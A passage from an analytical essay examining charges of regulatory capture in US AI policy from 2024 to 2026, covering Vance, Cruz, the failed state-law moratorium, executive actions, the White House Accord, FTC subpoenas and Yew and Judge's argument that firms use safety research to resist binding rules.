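The passage takes up about 80 of the 2,364 words in Vance's speech. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the administration's four priorities as American leadership in AI, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and policies that favour workers. Vance's main argument against regulation was that it could kill a new industry "just as it's taking off", which would be a reason to avoid heavy rules whether or not a large company had asked for them.

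Vance also promised in the speech that American law would treat "big tech, little tech and all other developers" alike. "Little tech" was Andreessen and Horowitz's term, and its use suggests that someone in the White House had listened to them. But Vance had made his argument about incumbents before he took office, so his vocabulary had changed more than his position.

The speech was not consistently hostile to incumbents. Vance complained that the GDPR imposed heavy compliance costs on smaller firms, which fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that small vendors at first lost more customers than Google did. But he also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies with international businesses, and the best known of these companies are very large.

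Some of Vance's allies openly sided with the large companies. *What Vance Left Unsaid in Paris* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, agreed with him about regulation but argued that American leadership in AI depends on Big Tech. ITIF wished he had criticized the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms partly to help smaller rivals. A politician worried mainly about incumbents might have supported that law.

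### Cruz and the companies that changed sides

Cruz made the charge more bluntly than Vance. At a meeting in 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he accused Big Tech and "the Radical Left" of working together to give federal agencies power over AI. He said this would harm entrepreneurs and put the United States behind China. The committee headlined his statement *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. But he supported narrow laws, such as a bill against fake sexual images that he promoted at the same meeting.

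In May 2025 Cruz, who by then chaired the committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing two years earlier, used the hearing to ask for regulation that would not slow American companies down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which lobbies for business, said the same day that Cruz was right and that the country needed "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation" to lead the global race.

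The largest companies had now come to share Cruz's preference for light regulation. If he had opposed AI rules because Big Tech wanted them, he had reason to ask whether light regulation would now benefit Big Tech. But he kept to his position, and that September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations.

Reed had told the Senate that a licensing system favours companies with time and lawyers, and applying for a waiver may also require a lot of both. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* criticizes the bill on broader grounds, calling it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of innovation.

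Cruz seems to have used the capture charge to justify a position he held anyway. His argument about China would have led him to the same position, and Altman's change of mind did not weaken it.

The argument about China needs its own answer, because proving whether or not Anthropic wanted to exclude its rivals would not settle it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself secure by removing AI safeguards to stay ahead. Abiri replies that AI's risks to national security call for stronger regulation.

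### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any regulation aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Senate Republicans then made compliance with it a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because the Senate's procedure for such bills allows only budgetary measures.

When Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times, the magazine Reason used the charge of capture to discredit him. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* told readers to be sceptical whenever the head of an incumbent firm asks for more regulation, and predicted that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard, with state laws to fill the gap until Congress passed one, but Reason did not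 explain how publishing safety tests would keep a competitor off the market.

The article's other arguments were better, and none of them depends on Amodei's motives:

- Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that 50 state transparency laws would be a burden and could even make models harder to understand.
- Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency. They included audits and, in some cases, criminal penalties.
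- Mittelsteadt added that no American law could stop someone abroad from building a dangerous system, but that it might hinder people who wanted to use AI for defence.

Mittelsteadt also called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". Amodei's first choice was the same, so the expert Reason quoted against him agreed with much of what he was asking for.

The moratorium was also far too broad to be a remedy for capture, because it would have blocked state laws that large companies opposed as well as those that helped them. For example, TechNet, which represents large technology companies, opposed SB 53, which was then before the California legislature.

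The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, and the budget bill passed without it, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, had warned that the moratorium could let Big Tech keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. She distrusted large companies much as Vance did, but she concluded that states should keep their laws.

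Fewer senators disliked the idea than the margin suggests. Cruz had tried to save it through a compromise with Blackburn, and he voted with the majority after the compromise collapsed. Still, the charge of capture and the arguments about China and conflicting state rules had not persuaded enough senators to pass it.

### The December 2025 order and later federal bills

On 11 December 2025, after Congress had refused to curb state AI laws by statute, Trump tried to do part of this by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous.

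The order's stated reasons were competition with America's adversaries, the difficulty of complying with 50 sets of rules, the risk that states would force ideological bias into AI models, and the effect of state laws on business outside their borders. It did not accuse any company of regulatory capture. It mentioned that conflicting rules are particularly hard on start-ups, but that can be true even if no large company designed or wanted the rules.

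Sacks had made the missing accusation two months earlier, when he blamed Anthropic for the states' "regulatory frenzy". His charge gave supporters of the moratorium a company to blame, and perhaps helped to rally start-ups behind the policy. But the administration had supported the moratorium before Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and before Sacks published his post.

The order could not repeal state laws by itself. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

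Two later federal proposals, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act of July 2026 and Anthropic's draft bill of October, would have overridden state laws on frontier AI but imposed national duties in their place. Anthropic, which Sacks had blamed for the state laws, was thus offering to help Congress replace them. The case for one national rule had outlasted the quarrel over Anthropic's motives because people on both sides could accept it.

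### Oversight in 2026

By mid-2026 the administration was restricting AI models itself. In June it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and it also proposed a system for vetting AI models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, now longed for Biden-style regulation. Politico found that executives who had supported deregulation called Trump's improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026).

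Their complaint exposes a weakness in the argument that fewer rules mean less capture. A start-up can read a published rule with a threshold and know whether it is covered. When officials decide case by case, companies that can get a meeting with them have an advantage, and these are usually large companies. The airlines Stigler wrote about also depended on the Civil Aeronautics Board's decisions about individual applicants.

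Trump continued to dismiss the danger, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Trump went further than Vance, whose question in Paris had left open whether AI was dangerous.

Conservative writers continued to make versions of the charge over the next few weeks. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word because big business was "the father of the regulations" and did not need to capture them. This is closer to Stigler's original idea, in which industries acquire regulation from the start. But Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers laws that an industry steers from the beginning, and requires the same proof for them. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on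 top*, proposed a financial motive, arguing that Anthropic needed AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating. That motive, if real, would apply equally to OpenAI, which had spent two years resisting most of the rules that lawmakers proposed.

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

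Aronoff (2026), in *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*, saw the new arrangement as a gift to the companies. Because the Accord is voluntary, it puts no burden on start-ups and is not an entry barrier. It could become one if the government later made standards that suit the six companies legally binding on everyone. The more immediate risk is that Congress treats the Accord as a substitute for a law, which would make it a possible case of corrosive capture.

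The companies had a reason to prefer an early, mild agreement. A month before the elections, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

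The investigation follows advice that critics of new AI laws had often given. Schmitt wanted Congress to look first at existing laws, and Reed urged the government to use them against companies that broke their promises to customers. But enforcing existing laws does not necessarily burden companies less than passing new ones. Anthropic said the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models, which is more than SB 53 has required. A broad law against deceiving consumers also has no revenue threshold, so it can apply to start-ups.

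Trump's position shifted again in November. Early that month he said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

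These remarks are compatible if Trump meant that the government may act against particular dangers but should not write demanding general rules. The condition he attached to guardrails was about China. If he had based his policy on a fear of helping incumbents, he would hardly have chosen an agreement with six of the industry's largest companies.

### The charge turned on its makers

Critics made the same charge against the opponents of regulation. One reply to the Little Tech essay in Tech Policy Press argued that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted to weaken the agency that protects the public from fraud. If the government actually protected consumers, it said, "a16z's investment portfolio may take a big hit". The reply also claimed that many venture capitalists would prefer autocracy to accountability, but offered only their financial interest as evidence.

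At the July 2024 hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that some large developers wanted regulators to examine only what an AI system produces and ignore how the company trained it, and that this served "their interests alone". She wanted public bodies to set the tests, so companies would not "grade their own homework".

The case for corrosive capture is stronger in one respect than the case that AI companies sought an entry barrier, because policy did shift. Trump repealed Biden's order and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws. Investors and companies also pushed for lighter regulation through open lobbying and very large political donations. But a critic still has to show that their efforts caused an appreciable part of the shift. Trump promised the repeal before the Little Tech campaign began, and the moratorium that the industry's lobbyists wanted failed in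 the Senate. The critic also has to show that the public is worse off, which people who think AI rules do more harm than good will dispute.

The fullest academic version of the counter-charge targets developers, including those that warn of catastrophe. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use their own safety work to ward off binding rules. They start from legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that people write software partly to reduce the burdens the law places on them. File-sharing programs, for example, made copyright hard to enforce.

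Yew and Judge find two ways in which AI companies can do something similar. They can avoid existing law, as when Google and Mastercard combined encrypted data about shoppers in 2018 and Google argued that encryption kept it from seeing anyone's identity. Or they can influence future law, for which the researchers examine three practices:

| Practice | Reason companies give for it | How it can weaken regulation |
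|---|---|---|
| Releasing "open-source" models | It speeds up innovation and research | It supports requests for exemptions, and companies can define the term to suit themselves |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | It measures risk scientifically | It makes voluntary commitments look like an adequate substitute for law |
| Using AI systems to supervise other AI systems | It makes models safer with less human work | It hides the people involved and makes it harder to decide who is liable |

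Their argument about testing bears most directly on catastrophic risk. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary policies, under which they promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of danger. But when legislators propose to make such duties binding, companies reply that the science is still "nascent". OpenAI used that word in 2023, and Anthropic made the same point in its 2024 letter on SB 1047 as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary policies look more respectable and gives a reason to delay binding rules.

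Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also fund grants for work on AI safety tests, while Britain's AI Safety Institute often keeps its findings about their models confidential. Yew and Judge compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to rate banks' bonds highly because the banks were paying for the ratings.

The paper does not show how often this works. In its best example of a changed law, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final text exempted much of it. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, but the request and the result don't prove that Google caused the exemption. Yew and Judge also don't claim that the safety techniques fail. A test can detect a dangerous model and still help the model's developer argue against a law.

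A developer could answer that companies can consistently call a test good enough for a voluntary policy but too immature for a statute. A company can change a flawed test within a week, while a legislature may take years to correct one it has written into law. This answer is reasonable if the company also says what evidence would make the science mature enough. Anthropic eventually did so in June 2026, when it said the evidence had arrived and proposed mandatory testing. Its October draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for the testers, which is close to the outcome Yew and Judge had warned about.

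Yew and Judge's paper poses problems for both sides of the debate about Anthropic. Sacks accused the company of using fear to bring about regulation, but the paper's examples suggest that it used safety research to avoid regulation. Anthropic may have done some of each at different times, supporting the rules it found acceptable and weakening the others. The paper is not about investors such as a16z, so it does little to support the claim that they practised capture.

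Noah, writing two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, drew a different conclusion from the fear of capture: the government should regulate AI but not leave the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, a company's self-interest is a reason to keep it from drafting the law, but has no bearing on whether there should be one.

Keeping AI companies out of policymaking is hard because they have most of the technical knowledge. California based much of SB 53 on a report by Governor Newsom's expert group, but the companies still won changes to the bill in the legislature.
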